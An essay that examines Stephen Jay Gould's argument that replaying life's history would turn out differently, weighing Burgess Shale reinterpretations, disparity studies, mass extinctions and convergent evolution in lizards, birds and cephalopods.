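Gould's prediction that a replay of the history of life would turn out differently assumes that this history once had real alternatives. He thought he had found them in the Burgess Shale, which preserves animals' soft parts as well as their shells. Charles Doolittle Walcott, head of the Smithsonian Institution, discovered the site in the Canadian Rockies in 1909. The animals lived about 508 million years ago, in the Cambrian period. Most of the main animal groups had appeared in the fossil record not long before, in what palaeontologists call the Cambrian explosion.

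Walcott assigned all his finds to modern groups. In the 1970s Harry Whittington of Cambridge University and his students Derek Briggs and Simon Conway Morris restudied the fossils and found several that seemed to fit no living group. One was *Opabinia*, which had five eyes and a long, flexible proboscis. Briggs (2015), in *Extraordinary fossils reveal the nature of Cambrian life*, recalls that a conference audience in Oxford burst out laughing when Whittington showed them his reconstruction. Whittington concluded that *Opabinia* had some features of arthropods (the group that includes insects, spiders and crabs) and some of segmented worms, but belonged to neither group.

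### Gould's case for a lottery

In *Wonderful Life*, Gould (1989) argued that Cambrian seas contained fewer species than today's (lower diversity) but a wider range of basic body designs (higher disparity). By his count, Whittington's team reconstructed about 25 basic designs among the Burgess arthropods alone, and only four led to successful later groups. He estimated that a major Burgess lineage had about a 90% chance of extinction.

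He then argued that nobody watching at the time could have predicted which lines would survive. *Marrella* was the most common arthropod in the deposit, and its line died out. Palaeontologists had only half a dozen specimens of *Sanctacaris*, yet it was related to a major living group. *Aysheaia*, a possible relative of the insects, was rare and crawled on sponges. Gould warned against explaining such results after the fact. He could say that the large predator *Anomalocaris* died out because its circular jaw could not close completely, but if it had survived, he would have been tempted to credit the same jaw for its survival.

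Finally, Gould applied the lottery to human origins. He believed that *Pikaia*, a ribbon-shaped swimmer about two inches long, was the earliest known chordate. Chordates are the phylum, or major animal group, that includes all vertebrates. If *Pikaia* did not survive in the replay, he wrote, "we are wiped out of future history".

To show how widely the results of a lottery could vary, Gould imagined that ten of a hundred designs survive, which can happen in more than 17 trillion ways. Despite the number of possible results, each design has a one-in-ten chance of surviving a fair draw. If five of the hundred could have led to intelligence, at least one of them would survive about 42% of the time. Gould called the probability of humanlike intelligence "vanishingly small," but on his own figures the Burgess extinctions account for only a small part of that improbability. Later events would have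 to account for the rest.

### Relatives for the strange animals

Gould's count of lost designs began to shrink soon after the book appeared. Conway Morris had reconstructed *Hallucigenia* as an animal that walked on stiff spines and had a row of tentacles along its back. Gould found this so implausible that he wondered whether the fossil was part of a larger animal. In 1991 Lars Ramsköld and Hou Xianguang turned the reconstruction upside down, putting the spines on the back and interpreting the tentacles as legs. The animal now looked like a relative of the velvet worms, soft-bodied animals that still live in damp forests.

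Palaeontologists used the idea of a stem group to place other strange animals. The arthropod stem group consists of extinct animals that are more closely related to living arthropods than to anything else alive, but branched off before the last common ancestor of the living ones. Such an animal may have some arthropod features and lack others. Whittington had written to a colleague that *Opabinia* could not be an arthropod because it had no jointed legs. A stem-group animal would lack them if its lineage split off before jointed legs evolved. Briggs reports that specialists now place *Opabinia* on this stem, just below *Anomalocaris* and its relatives.

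Whittington had also accepted a prevailing theory of the time, the zoologist Sidnie Manton's view that the main groups of arthropods had evolved separately. He drew their history as parallel lines with no common ancestor, so an animal that fitted none of the lines looked like another separate design.

The process continued in 2026 with *Dinomischus*, another animal that Conway Morris had found hard to relate to any living group. In *Edrathina obditchia, an Ediacaran stem-group ctenophore from the Fermeuse Formation of Newfoundland*, McIlroy (2026) treats *Dinomischus* and its Cambrian relatives as stem-group comb jellies and adds a probable older relative, about 551 million years old, that anchored itself to the sea floor with a broad disc.

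The Newfoundland fossil also bears on another of Gould's examples. It dates from the Ediacaran period, just before the Cambrian, when many large animals were flat and soft-bodied. Gould liked the palaeontologist Dolf Seilacher's suggestion that most of them were a separate experiment in many-celled life that failed completely, though he presented it as plausible but unproven. If they had prevailed, Gould thought, animals might never have developed internal organs, and probably nothing would have become conscious. An Ediacaran comb jelly would mean that the division between the failed experiment and the ancestors of modern animals was less sharp than Gould supposed, though Seilacher could still be right about other animals of the period.

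*Opabinia* has no living descendants, whether we classify it as a separate phylum or an early branch of the arthropod tree. The new classification matters more for what a replay of evolution might produce. If many of the lineages that died out were early relatives of those that survived, a different set of survivors could still have given rise to animals much like arthropods.

### Measuring the range of designs

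Counting phyla is a poor way to measure disparity, because the count depends on how willing people are to name new ones. A better method scores each species on many anatomical features. The scores place each species as a point in a space of possible forms, called a morphospace, where similar species lie close together. *The Evolution of Morphological Diversity*, a review by the palaeontologist Mike Foote, lists several ways to measure the spread of the points, including variance, range and the average distance between pairs.

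Briggs, Fortey and Wills (1992), in *Morphological disparity in the Cambrian*, applied this approach to arthropods and found that living species are about as disparate as Cambrian ones. They concluded that earlier workers had overestimated the range of Cambrian designs by setting aside as "problematic" any animal that did not fit a classification based on living species. They later made the comparison with six measures, four based on overall form and two on the branching of the family tree, and none showed markedly greater disparity in the Cambrian.

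Gould had defended his position a year before the first of these results, in *The disparity of the Burgess Shale arthropod fauna* (1991). Some critics had argued that Burgess arthropods fitted into an ordinary family tree and so could not have been unusually disparate. He replied that a family tree records the order in which lineages branched, while disparity concerns how different the animals became, and close relatives can look very different. Another objection was that features such as the number of body segments seem important only because they later came to distinguish major groups. Gould answered that there was good reason to give these features extra weight, because they had since become fixed in development. He conceded, however, that nobody could confidently establish greater early disparity without measuring it. When the measurements came out against him, he and Foote published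 a comment in *Science*, *Cambrian and recent morphological diversity* (1992).

Arthropods have had half a billion years since the Cambrian to spread through the seas, onto land and into the air. If the Cambrian species were already as varied in form as those alive today, the group reached much of its range early, and that part of Gould's picture still holds. But the measurements do not support his claim that the range was greatest at the start and then shrank. The speed of the early expansion is also uncertain. Fortey, Briggs and Wills, in *The Cambrian evolutionary 'explosion'*, point out that the earliest known trilobites already differed from one another in form and from region to region, which implies an earlier history that left no known fossils. The lineages may have separated well before their striking differences appear in the rocks.

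The evidence from other animals is mixed. Scalidophorans are marine worms with spiny, retractable front ends. *Exotic cuticular specializations in a Cambrian scalidophoran* (2025) reports that earlier analyses found the Cambrian forms no more varied than the living ones, and if anything slightly less so. It also describes a new Cambrian worm, *Scalidodendron*, with tree-like projections unlike anything known in the rest of the group. Most of the earlier analyses compared larger body features, so they could have missed variety at this finer scale.

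Some evidence from arthropods favours Gould. *Variation in appendages in early Cambrian bradoriids* describes three small species with similar two-part shells but unexpectedly different limbs underneath. *Cephalic and Limb Anatomy of a New Isoxyid from the Burgess Shale* reports that the frontmost pair of limbs became less varied as the major arthropod body plans became established. Gould's related claim that no new phylum appeared after the Cambrian has also gained support. Bryozoans, or moss animals, had long looked like an exception, but *Extraordinary Fossils Solve a 500-Million-Year Evolution Mystery* (Nield, 2026) reports on Cambrian bryozoan fossils.

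The widest comparison, *Evolution of Metazoan Morphological Disparity* (2018) by Bradley Deline and colleagues, covers the whole animal kingdom. It found that many groups reached their greatest disparity early, but that several of the largest, including arthropods, molluscs and chordates, kept expanding and took the animal kingdom far beyond its Cambrian range. It also found that the wide gaps between living phyla exist partly because extinction removed the forms in between. Gould was therefore right that much of the early variety disappeared, but wrong to think that later evolution only produced variations on the few designs that were left.

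These results weaken Gould's premise about the number of designs, but they don't test his premise that luck determined which animals survived. Survival could have been a matter of chance even if the animals were closely related. *Wonderful Strife*, a retrospective by Briggs and Fortey, credits Gould with provoking the attempts to measure disparity.

### *Pikaia* turned over

Gould based his account of *Pikaia* on about thirty specimens and a short description by Conway Morris and Whittington. Conway Morris and Jean-Bernard Caron published a full study in 2012, after which most specialists accepted that the animal was related to the chordates. Some of its anatomy remained puzzling. It seemed to have a tube of unknown purpose along its back, and its muscle blocks bent in the opposite direction from those of a fish. Lacalli (2024), in *The Cambrian fossil Pikaia, and the origin of chordate somites*,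 noted that the supposed notochord, the rod that stiffens a chordate's back, was thinner than it should have been if it worked like the notochord of living animals.

Mussini, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A new interpretation of Pikaia*, resolved most of these problems by turning the animal upside down. They reinterpreted the tube along the back as a gut along the belly, and identified traces of sediment and possible food inside it. They also reinterpreted a dark strand, which Conway Morris and Caron had tentatively called a blood vessel, as a nerve cord. It runs along the back, as in all chordates, and widens towards the head before dividing to supply two tentacles. In this orientation, the muscle blocks also bend the right way. Mussini and colleagues found no clear notochord, but note that undoubted fossil chordates often lack a preserved one. Karma Nanglu, a palaeontologist not involved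 in the study, told The New York Times (2024) that the reversal was conceivable.

They then compared 102 kinds of animal, living and extinct, on 625 features and classified *Pikaia* as a stem-group chordate, a branch that separated before the last common ancestor of all living chordates. Gould was therefore right to connect it with us, but it was one of several stem-group chordates. *Yunnanozoon* and the vetulicolians, which had a large front section for filtering water and a segmented tail, branched off even earlier.

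Fossils of early vertebrate relatives are more damaging to Gould's argument. *Myllokunmingia* comes from Chinese rocks several million years older than the Burgess Shale, and *Metaspriggina* comes from the Cambrian of North America. Mussini and colleagues place both closer to living vertebrates than *Pikaia* is. The line that led to us had therefore already split from *Pikaia*'s by the time the Burgess Shale *Pikaia* lived. *Pikaia* may well have died out without descendants, and even if it did, vertebrates, including people, could still have evolved.

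Gould had partly protected himself against this. He wrote that *Pikaia* need not be our ancestor, and that other chordates must have lived at the same time. He inferred that the whole phylum had a precarious future from the rarity of *Pikaia* in the Burgess Shale and the absence of chordates from other deposits of about the same age that preserve soft parts. It turned out that chordates were absent from those deposits only because collectors had not yet found them. Several kinds of chordate lived in what are now China and Canada, so more than one lineage would have had to die out for the phylum to disappear. That could still have happened, particularly if their similar bodies made them vulnerable to the same dangers, but the fossils no longer give much reason to think it nearly did.

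### Gould and Conway Morris

Conway Morris was one of the heroes of *Wonderful Life*, and he had expressed much the same view of the fossils as Gould before the book appeared. Gould quotes him as writing in 1985 that an observer in the Cambrian would presumably have had "no means of predicting" which early animals would succeed. Conway Morris was discussing *Wiwaxia*, a small creature covered in scales and spines, and suggested that if the clock could be turned back, wiwaxiids might have prospered instead of molluscs.

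Conway Morris had changed his mind by 1998, when he published *The Crucible of Creation*. American Scientist's *Cambrian Conflict* (1998) presented the book as an assault on Gould's interpretation. Conway Morris now denied that the Ediacaran animals were a failed experiment, arguing that their descendants were still alive as cnidarians, the phylum of corals and jellyfish. He also used convergence to argue that similar kinds of animal would appear whichever lineages happened to survive. He and Gould debated this in *Natural History* at the end of that year. Conway Morris granted that evolution could have taken an enormous number of paths after the Cambrian, but he thought they led to a much narrower range of results.

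Much of the disagreement is about which outcomes matter. Conway Morris's 1985 observation still holds for the survival of molluscs in particular, since nobody has identified a feature that would have let an observer choose them over the wiwaxiids. But if the outcome that matters is the survival of some soft-bodied grazer with protective armour, either group would qualify. The fossils can help with the question about molluscs, but they do not show what the descendants of the wiwaxiids would have become.

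Gould suspected that survival was a matter of luck because he found no evidence that the lineages that died out were inferior. But half a dozen flattened specimens reveal little about how an animal bred, how its young developed, or what temperatures and diseases it could tolerate. A difference in any of these could have determined which animals survived, and the fossils would not show it. Gould admitted that "we do not know for sure that the Burgess decimation was a lottery", and this is still unknown.

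### What mass extinctions select

Mass extinctions provide better evidence on luck because palaeontologists can compare large numbers of shelly species before and after them. Gould proposed two reasons why success in ordinary times might not predict survival in a mass extinction.

Under Gould's random model, extinction resembles a lottery. His main example was the end-Permian extinction, about 250 million years ago, which David Raup estimated killed 96% of species. Gould argued that with so few survivors, some groups must have disappeared through bad luck. This is correct for small groups but would seldom apply to large ones, so a lineage is most at risk from chance while it has few species. If each species has an independent 4% chance of surviving, a group of ten species has about a 34% chance of keeping at least one, and a group of a hundred has about a 98% chance.

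David Jablonski tested whether features known to help marine molluscs survive or form new species in normal times also helped them during a mass extinction. Gould reports that none of them made a difference. About the only thing that improved a group's chances was a wide geographic range, perhaps because a widespread group is more likely to have members somewhere that escapes the worst. This is good evidence that the qualities natural selection normally favors can fail to help during a mass extinction. It is weaker evidence that survival is random, since range did matter and Jablonski could test only the features he could measure.

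Gould preferred his second model, in which survivors have features that help them through an extinction, but those features evolved for unrelated reasons. Diatoms, single-celled algae that drift in the sea, survived the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period much better than most other plankton. When nutrients run out, many diatoms can turn into resting spores, which sink and shut down almost all activity. This ability evolved because it helped them cope with the seasons. After an asteroid struck about 66 million years ago, dust may have blocked out the sunlight, and the same ability could have kept diatoms alive until the light returned.

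Mammals may have had similar luck. Small animals seem to do better in most mass extinctions, for reasons that Gould said nobody understood well. He thought mammals were small at the time because dinosaurs already filled the niches for large land animals, so the small size that reflected their failure in ordinary times helped them survive the extinction.

If the second model is right, survival depended less on chance than it seems. If the same asteroid hit the same world again, diatoms and small mammals should usually survive again, because they would still have the same advantages. Chance still affected the outcome through the asteroid's arrival, which had nothing to do with life on Earth, and through the features that animals happened to have when it hit. The outcome was therefore contingent, but much of its improbability came from one event rather than from thousands of separate chance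 survivals.

### The world without the impact

Gould thought that dinosaurs would have kept mammals small if the asteroid had missed. He did not expect dinosaurs to become conscious either. They were not evolving markedly larger brains, and he suggested that reptiles might be incapable of evolving them.

The first part of this argument is fairly strong. Mammals and dinosaurs coexisted for so long that it is hard to believe mammals were about to take over. Later finds suggest that early mammals were more varied than Gould thought, and one specimen of the badger-sized *Repenomamus* from China had eaten a young dinosaur. But even *Repenomamus* was tiny beside the large dinosaurs. Without the impact, the particular sequence that led to apes and then to people would very probably not have happened.

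It is harder to say that no intelligent animal would have evolved without the impact. Over the next 66 million years, ice sheets spread and grassland replaced forest in many regions, and dinosaurs might have declined or changed in response. Gould's doubt about their brains also looks weaker now, because birds are living dinosaurs and some crows and parrots solve problems about as well as apes do. None of this makes an intelligent dinosaur likely, but the argument that mammals needed the impact does not by itself establish that intelligence needed it.

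### One run of history

Fossils can show whether a particular kind of extinction was selective, because each event affects many lineages at once. If a thousand species of mollusc face the same catastrophe, we can look for a pattern in which ones lived and which died. We can also compare successive extinctions, to a limited extent. If a trait helps in several of them, as small size seems to, its benefit is more than an accident of one event.

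We cannot use the fossil record to estimate how often intelligence would evolve, because we would need to compare many histories and the record covers only one. If somebody proved that the Burgess survivors were a random sample of the animals alive at the time, we would know that a replay would probably begin with different survivors. We would still not know what share of the possible sets of survivors would eventually produce an intelligent animal. The fossils we have would look the same whether that share was one in two or one in a billion.

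## What repeated evolution shows

The history of life happened only once, but insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats independently evolved wings from ancestors that could not fly. Such convergence is the closest thing in nature to repeating an experiment. If separate lineages evolve the same solution, it did not depend on the accidents of any one of them, and the number of times it evolved helps us estimate how often a replay of that history would produce it.

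Suppose flight evolves λ times on average in a history that starts from the first animals, and that the origins are unconnected random events. The chance that a replay contains at least one flying animal is then

P(at least one origin) = 1 − e^(−λ)

Biologists count four origins of flight. If λ, the expected number of origins per replay, were only 1.4, the chance of four or more would be about one in twenty, but flight would still have a 75% chance of evolving at least once in each replay. We can infer much less from a trait that evolved only once, especially if we could not have existed to count its origins without it.

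The estimate can be wrong if the lineages are not independent, or if we chose flight because we already knew that it recurred. It also covers only what came after the starting point, so the four kinds of wing are not evidence of how likely animals were to evolve in the first place.

### Conway Morris's case for intelligence

Simon Conway Morris, who once shared Gould's view of the Burgess animals, became the leading advocate of treating convergence as evidence that evolution has few possible outcomes. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, repeats the conclusion he had defended in an earlier book, that "something very like a human is an evolutionary inevitability".

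Much of his evidence consists of resemblances. Flight evolved at least twice among the theropods, the dinosaur group that includes birds, and he thinks it may have done so four times. *Effigia*, a Triassic reptile that was not a dinosaur, looked strikingly like the ostrich-like dinosaurs that came later. A single-celled parasite of marine worms has evolved to resemble a tapeworm, with attachment structures and a chain of segments that break away.

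Conway Morris also argues that the great transitions were easier than they look, because many of the necessary parts already existed. Sponges have no nerves, but they make many of the proteins that nerve cells in other animals use to receive signals. Plants make acetylcholine, one of the chemicals that carry those signals, and the growing tips of bamboo can contain it at 80 times the concentration found in a rat's brain. Sodium channels, which let nerve cells fire, evolved separately in bacteria.

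Already having the parts of a nervous system makes one possible and presumably more likely, but it is hard to say how much more likely. Sponges have had at least as long as animals with brains to evolve a nervous system from these parts, but have not. The 2010 review also gives little detail on the step that matters most here. It mentions the cognition of crows and their relatives only in passing, although it calls this the point where convergence is most important.

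In April 2026 Conway Morris won the Templeton Prize, an award of more than $1.4 million for using the sciences to explore humankind's place in the universe. Freeman Dyson, one of the two people Gould had criticised in 1983, won it in 2000. The John Templeton Foundation's announcement, *Simon Conway Morris Awarded 2026 Templeton Prize* (2026), describes Conway Morris's view more cautiously than he had. It says that intelligence, "even high intelligence, may be a regular outworking of the evolutionary process", however often we replay the tape. It also distinguishes his position from Intelligent Design, which he has long criticised. In his view, the ordinary laws of nature make the universe friendly to life. The prize honours a body of work and adds no evidence about how often intelligence evolves. In his own statement, Conway Morris said his work had now led him to the question of human uniqueness.

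He thinks intelligent life may still exist only on Earth, because the conditions for the origin of life may be so restrictive that it never began anywhere else. Gould, by contrast, suspected that the origin of life was close to inevitable and that intelligence was the unlikely accident.

### Anole lizards on four islands

A good test of convergence needs several separate histories with similar starting points, and a way to count the outcomes that did not match. *Anolis* lizards, or anoles, come closer to meeting these requirements than almost any other animals. They live on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico, the four large islands of the Greater Antilles. According to UC Davis' *Lizards show evolution's predictability*, they began to colonise the islands about 40 million years ago and now number 119 species there.

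Most of these species belong to one of six body types, which biologists call ecomorphs. Each type is named after the part of the vegetation where its members live.

| Ecomorph | Typical build | Islands |
|---|---|---|
| Crown-giant | Very large, with a big head | All four |
| Trunk-crown | Large toepads, often green | All four |
| Trunk | Small, with a flattened body | Cuba, Hispaniola |
| Trunk-ground | Stocky, with long hind legs | All four |
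| Twig | Slender, with very short legs | All four |
| Grass-bush | Slender, with a very long tail | Cuba, Hispaniola, Puerto Rico |

The lizards' builds suit their habitats. For example, long legs make a lizard fast on a broad trunk but clumsy on a twig, where short legs give a better grip.

The resemblance alone does not prove convergence, because each type might have evolved once and then spread to the other islands, either by crossing the sea or when land that was once joined broke apart. Losos, Jackman and colleagues (1998), in *Historical contingency and determinism in replicated adaptive radiations of island lizards*, used a family tree to test this. If twig anoles had a single origin, those on Cuba and Jamaica should be each other's closest relatives. The tree showed instead that the same set of specialists had evolved independently on different islands.

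Long-jawed spiders in Hawaii also have matching specialists on different islands, adapted to moss, leaf litter, twigs or bark, but much of their similarity is inherited rather than independently evolved. In the review *Adaptive Radiation, Ecological Opportunity, and Evolutionary Determinism*, Losos (2010) reports that the spiders' family tree implies six changes from one type to another and eight journeys between islands by a type that already existed.

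Anoles with independent origins might still match by luck. Mahler, Ingram and colleagues pointed out in *Testing for exceptional among-island convergence in Greater Antillean Anolis* that a group with many species will produce some look-alikes by chance. A biologist can also always choose the most similar pairs to photograph. The researchers therefore looked at whole faunas, using body measurements from 100 of the species. Jonathan Losos explains their two tests in a 2013 post on the blog *Anole Annals*.

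In one test, researchers matched each species with the most similar lizard on another island and measured how much the two differed in traits such as limb length, head length and toepad scales. They then simulated the group's evolution many times without any pull towards shared forms. The real lizards were much more similar to their counterparts than the simulated lizards were to theirs.

The other test used a model in which selection draws a trait towards a best value, or adaptive peak. Such models usually describe the change in a trait x over a short time as

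dx = α(θ − x)dt + σdW

where θ is the peak, α is the strength of the pull towards it, and the last term adds random wandering. A computer program lets branches of the family tree move to new peaks whenever this improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. It then checks whether unrelated branches can share a peak. Mahler, Ingram and colleagues (2013), in *Exceptional Convergence on the Macroevolutionary Landscape in Island Lizard Radiations*, concluded that similar sets of peaks had led to "striking convergence of entire faunas on four islands".

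Much did not recur, however. Anoles filled 21 of the 24 possible combinations of six types and four islands, but that figure overstates the repetition because biologists drew up the list of types by noticing which ones repeated. The list leaves out *Chamaeleolis*, a group of slow, chameleon-like anoles that crush snails and live only on Cuba, and a leaf-litter species found only on Hispaniola. *Evolutionary opportunity and the limits of community similarity in replicate radiations* compares Jamaica with Hispaniola and finds that their anole communities converge in the lowlands but diverge in the highlands.

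Poe and Anderson (2019), in *The existence and evolution of morphotypes in Anolis lizards*, avoided the problem with the list by having a computer group 336 species, including those of the American mainland, by their measurements. They also ran the peak-finding program on the whole group. Of 74 moves to a new peak, 60 led to a peak that another lineage had also reached, and 14, about one in five, led to a peak that no other lineage had reached. Mainland anoles converged about as often as island ones, so repetition seems to be common in anoles generally, not just on Caribbean islands.

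Gould might have answered that little lizards were never his subject, and Losos recalls that Gould once told a reporter something similar. Kevin de Queiroz, one of the biologists behind the 1998 study, commented under Losos's post that Gould would have denied that the same species would evolve again, but not that the same ecomorphs would. Luke Mahler replied that the later chapters of *Wonderful Life* apply contingency to mammals and predatory birds that evolved over the same period as the anoles. He suspected that Gould would have expected less matching than the lizards show. Mahler seems right about that, but de Queiroz's point matters more for intelligence, because an intelligent animal, like a twig anole, is a general kind of animal that several species can be.

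### Innovations that seem to have happened once

Convergence would tell us little about the history of life if life's most important innovations had each evolved only once. In 2006, the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij reviewed 23 innovations that biologists thought were unique, including the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language, and another 55 that had evolved repeatedly, according to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*. Most of the unique ones were more than half a billion years old, with language the exception.

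If important innovations were unique because they were hard to evolve, we might expect to find unique ones from every period. Vermeij suggested that old innovations may only look unique because the evidence of other origins has been lost. Suppose five lineages evolve the same feature, and each has a 20% chance of leaving either living descendants or a recognisable fossil. In about a third of cases, we would never know the feature had existed. In about 60% of the rest, we would see a single origin and might take it for extraordinary luck.

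Vermeij also thought that an early success could prevent later ones. Once primitive organisms shared a genetic code, they could exchange genes, and any organism with a different code would have been at a disadvantage. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* makes a similar argument about the ability to live on light energy. That ability evolved twice early in the history of life, by quite different chemical routes, and the two groups then made it hard for a third to become established. The lack of a third origin therefore need not mean that the first two were difficult.

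These are good reasons not to treat a single origin as proof of improbability, but they don't show that any of the unique innovations evolved more than once. An innovation that evolved only once, against enormous odds, would leave the same evidence as one that evolved in several lineages of which all but one died out. Vermeij inferred that photosynthesis, seeds, bones and even language would reappear in another history because they are so useful. For the unique innovations on his list, that inference depends mostly on his judgement of their usefulness. The list of 78 innovations is also not a random sample. Someone who divided "feathers" into several smaller innovations, or counted all hard skeletons as one, would get a different ratio of unique to repeated innovations.

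A later study by Vermeij and Tracy Thomson complicates Vermeij's earlier explanation. They identified 96 unique traits in molluscs, whose shells give them an excellent fossil record. According to UC Davis' *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks Has Declined*, 46 of the traits appeared in the first 96 million years of molluscan history and the other 50 in the following 444 million. The rate fell from about one every two million years to one every nine million. Vermeij now treats much of this early uniqueness as real, saying that events in the earliest stages are unique and later ones repeat. This view is closer to Gould's argument, which was mainly about the beginnings of major groups.

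Language fits neither of Vermeij's explanations well. It arose too recently for evidence of other origins to have disappeared as thoroughly as evidence from half a billion years ago, though speech leaves no direct fossils. Humans may now be preventing other species from developing language, but there were no humans to prevent it 20 million years ago.

### Failures, relatives and isolated lands

Conway Morris's book lists hundreds of convergent traits, but to learn how probable a trait is, we also need to know how many lineages had the opportunity to evolve it and did not. An example from his 2010 review shows how easily we can overlook these failures. The frogs of Madagascar and Asia have evolved matching sets of burrowers, tree-dwellers and inhabitants of fast streams, but Asia has no counterpart to Madagascar's brightly coloured poisonous frogs. Conway Morris answers that similar poisonous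 frogs live in Central and South America. This is a genuine case of convergence, but he widened the search from Asia to the whole world after the first comparison failed, and almost any animal will have a counterpart somewhere if we search enough places.

In his review, Losos tries to count more fairly and concludes that whole sets of matching species are rare, even though individual cases of convergence are common. Matching sets occur mainly among close relatives that disperse poorly and live on islands or in lakes in the same region. Many of the types of cichlid fish in each of the great African lakes have no match in the others, although these fishes are often cited as another example of matching sets.

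Most of the cases involve close relatives, which raises another difficulty. Two anole species inherited nearly the same genes, embryonic development and limbs from a recent ancestor. If both then evolve short legs, the reason may be a shared developmental system that makes short legs easy to produce. The philosopher Russell Powell argues that such repetition is weak evidence against Gould because it depends on the common ancestor having had that system. A different ancestor might have led to different repetitions. Powell considers the most informative cases to be those in which selection produces similar results from very different starting materials.

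The evidence supports Powell's concern. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* reports that two lineages are less likely to evolve the same adaptation through the same genes the longer ago they separated. Flexible growth, however, is an unlikely reason that anoles have the same body types on every island. Lizards raised on different surfaces can grow somewhat different skeletons, but Feiner, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Plasticity and evolutionary convergence in the locomotor skeleton*, found that these responses differed between species and did not consistently help the lizards move. Shared genes could still contribute to the pattern.

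Day geckos are some evidence of what happens when evolution starts from a different ancestor. They live on islands in the Indian Ocean and, like anoles, are mostly small, green, insect-eating lizards that climb trees with sticky toepads and defend territories by day. Their last common ancestor with anoles lived about 175 million years ago. Day geckos have also split into species that use different parts of the habitat, but their legs and toepads vary much less than those of anoles. None specialises in twigs or grass. Some divide up the habitat by type of tree, with some species living on palms and others on other trees, which anoles never do. Losos suggests that chameleons may already have occupied the twigs, or that geckos cling so well that they had less need to evolve different leg lengths.

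Losos and Ricklefs (2009) note that isolated islands often have plants and animals unlike those anywhere else. Before people arrived, New Zealand had no land mammals except bats, and nothing like a deer evolved there. Its large browsers were moa, flightless birds with no trace of wings. The kiwi searched the forest floor for worms using nostrils at the tip of its bill. Madagascar has the aye-aye, a lemur that taps on wood to find grubs, gnaws a hole with teeth that never stop growing, and hooks the grubs out with a thin middle finger.

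One reply is that the role recurred although the body did not. Moa did much of what deer do. The aye-aye feeds on grubs in wood, as woodpeckers do, and in New Guinea, which also lacks woodpeckers, striped possums extract grubs with an elongated fourth finger. This reply is better than saying that the environments were special, which an essay in Nautilus offers as an explanation for evolutionary one-offs in general. Forests with leaves to browse are common, so that explanation is hard to apply to the moa. These cases fit Gould's distinction between the specific and general claims quite well, because they count against expecting a humanoid but do not rule out intelligence in another body.

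Lemurs have lived on Madagascar for more than 50 million years, and monkeys have lived in South America for more than 30 million. Both groups started with the grasping hands and forward-facing eyes that our ancestors had. Neither produced anything like a human being, although South American capuchin monkeys crack nuts with stones.

### Apes, crows and octopuses

Gould wrote that conscious intelligence had evolved only once. That now looks wrong if intelligence means solving new problems flexibly, through learning, planning or tool use.

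Chimpanzees strip twigs to fish for termites. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs and cut others from the edges of leaves, and captive cockatoos have invented tools that nobody has seen their species use in the wild. The last common ancestor of apes and birds lived more than 300 million years ago and had a small brain, so neither group simply inherited these abilities. Crows and parrots are not especially close relatives either, which suggests that high intelligence evolved at least twice among birds. Their brains are small, but Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found in 2016 that they are densely packed with neurons, and that some parrots and crows have as many neurons in the forebrain as monkeys with much larger brains.

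The brains also differ in layout. Mammals do much of their complex processing in the cortex, a layered sheet of cells. Birds use clusters of cells that develop from the pallium, the upper part of the embryonic forebrain, which also gives rise to the cortex in mammals. For decades, anatomists argued over whether the circuits in the two groups were inherited from a common ancestor or evolved separately.

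Three studies published together in *Science* in February 2025 suggest that birds and mammals inherited parts of these brain circuits from a common ancestor and evolved other parts separately. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues traced when and where neurons form in the embryos of chickens, geckos and mice. Sensory circuits that work similarly in adults came from different regions of the pallium and formed at different times, which is good evidence that birds and mammals evolved them separately. Bastienne Zaremba, Henrik Kaessmann and colleagues compared cell types and found that the neurons that inhibit other neurons had changed little since the common ancestor, while many of those that excite other neurons had diverged. Nikolai Hecker, Stein Aerts and colleagues examined the DNA switches that control genes in these cells and found that some excitatory neurons in birds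 still had switches resembling those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

So crows and apes are only partly independent trials. Both lineages started with the same sort of forebrain and much the same stock of cells, then separately evolved the circuits that give them similar abilities.

Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are a stronger test, because their lineage separated from ours about 600 million years ago, when the common ancestor had at most a very simple nervous system. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms. Some octopuses carry coconut shells to use as shelters. In 2021, Alexandra Schnell and colleagues showed that cuttlefish would ignore a piece of prawn for up to two minutes to get live shrimp, which they preferred. It is uncertain how closely these abilities match those of a crow, because the animals live so differently that few tests are fair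 to both.

If we accept all of these cases, flexible problem-solving evolved several times among animals with nerve cells, so it is likely to evolve again in a replay that starts from such animals. We cannot infer the same for a replay that starts from bacteria. Complex cells, animals and nerve cells each seem to have evolved only once or very few times, and convergence among their descendants does not show how likely those origins were.

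### The elephant's nose

In *Paleontological Tests* (2007), the astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver makes the most determined case that human-like intelligence is not convergent. He was responding to students of his and astronomers who believed that animals tend to become more intelligent over time until one species builds a radio telescope. The astronomers included Frank Drake, who made the first radio search for extraterrestrial intelligence in 1960. Lineweaver named this belief the Planet of the Apes hypothesis, after the 1968 film in which other apes take over once humans have lost the power of speech.

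Much of the evidence for such a trend comes from the encephalisation quotient, a measure of brain size relative to body size:

E.Q. = brain weight / (k × body weight^(2/3))

The constant k sets the average for living mammals at 1. (Some researchers use a power of 3/4.) The quotient climbs steeply along the line leading to humans over the past 200 million years.

Lineweaver replied that if we choose the elephant because it has the longest nose and trace its ancestors back, their noses will get shorter and shorter, but this doesn't show that evolution tends towards long noses. Similarly, we chose brain size because ours is extreme, so its history in our lineage was bound to look like an increase. To find a general trend, we would have to look at lineages chosen for some other reason, and most of those in the graph stayed at about the same level after they separated from ours.

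This argument rules out the human line as evidence, but not dolphins, birds, or the hoofed and carnivorous mammals, whose quotients also rose after they had split from our ancestors. Lineweaver attributed those increases to shared history. He calculated that animals that evolved eyes separately had been apart for roughly 500 million of life's 4,000 million years, about 12% of the time. Before that they had common ancestors, which had already evolved the chemistry for detecting light. Dolphins and people likewise started with the same head, the same kinds of neuron and the same genetic controls for altering a brain, none of which an alien would have.

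Lineweaver is right that such cases are poor evidence about aliens, who would have to evolve neurons, or something equivalent, independently. But the fraction of their history that two lineages share is a crude guide to whether they evolved a particular feature independently. A better test is whether the feature was present, or nearly present, before they split. By that test, the circuits of birds and mammals are more independent than his percentage suggests. And if a replay of Earth's history starts from early animals, shared features such as neurons are part of the starting conditions and do not count against the estimate.

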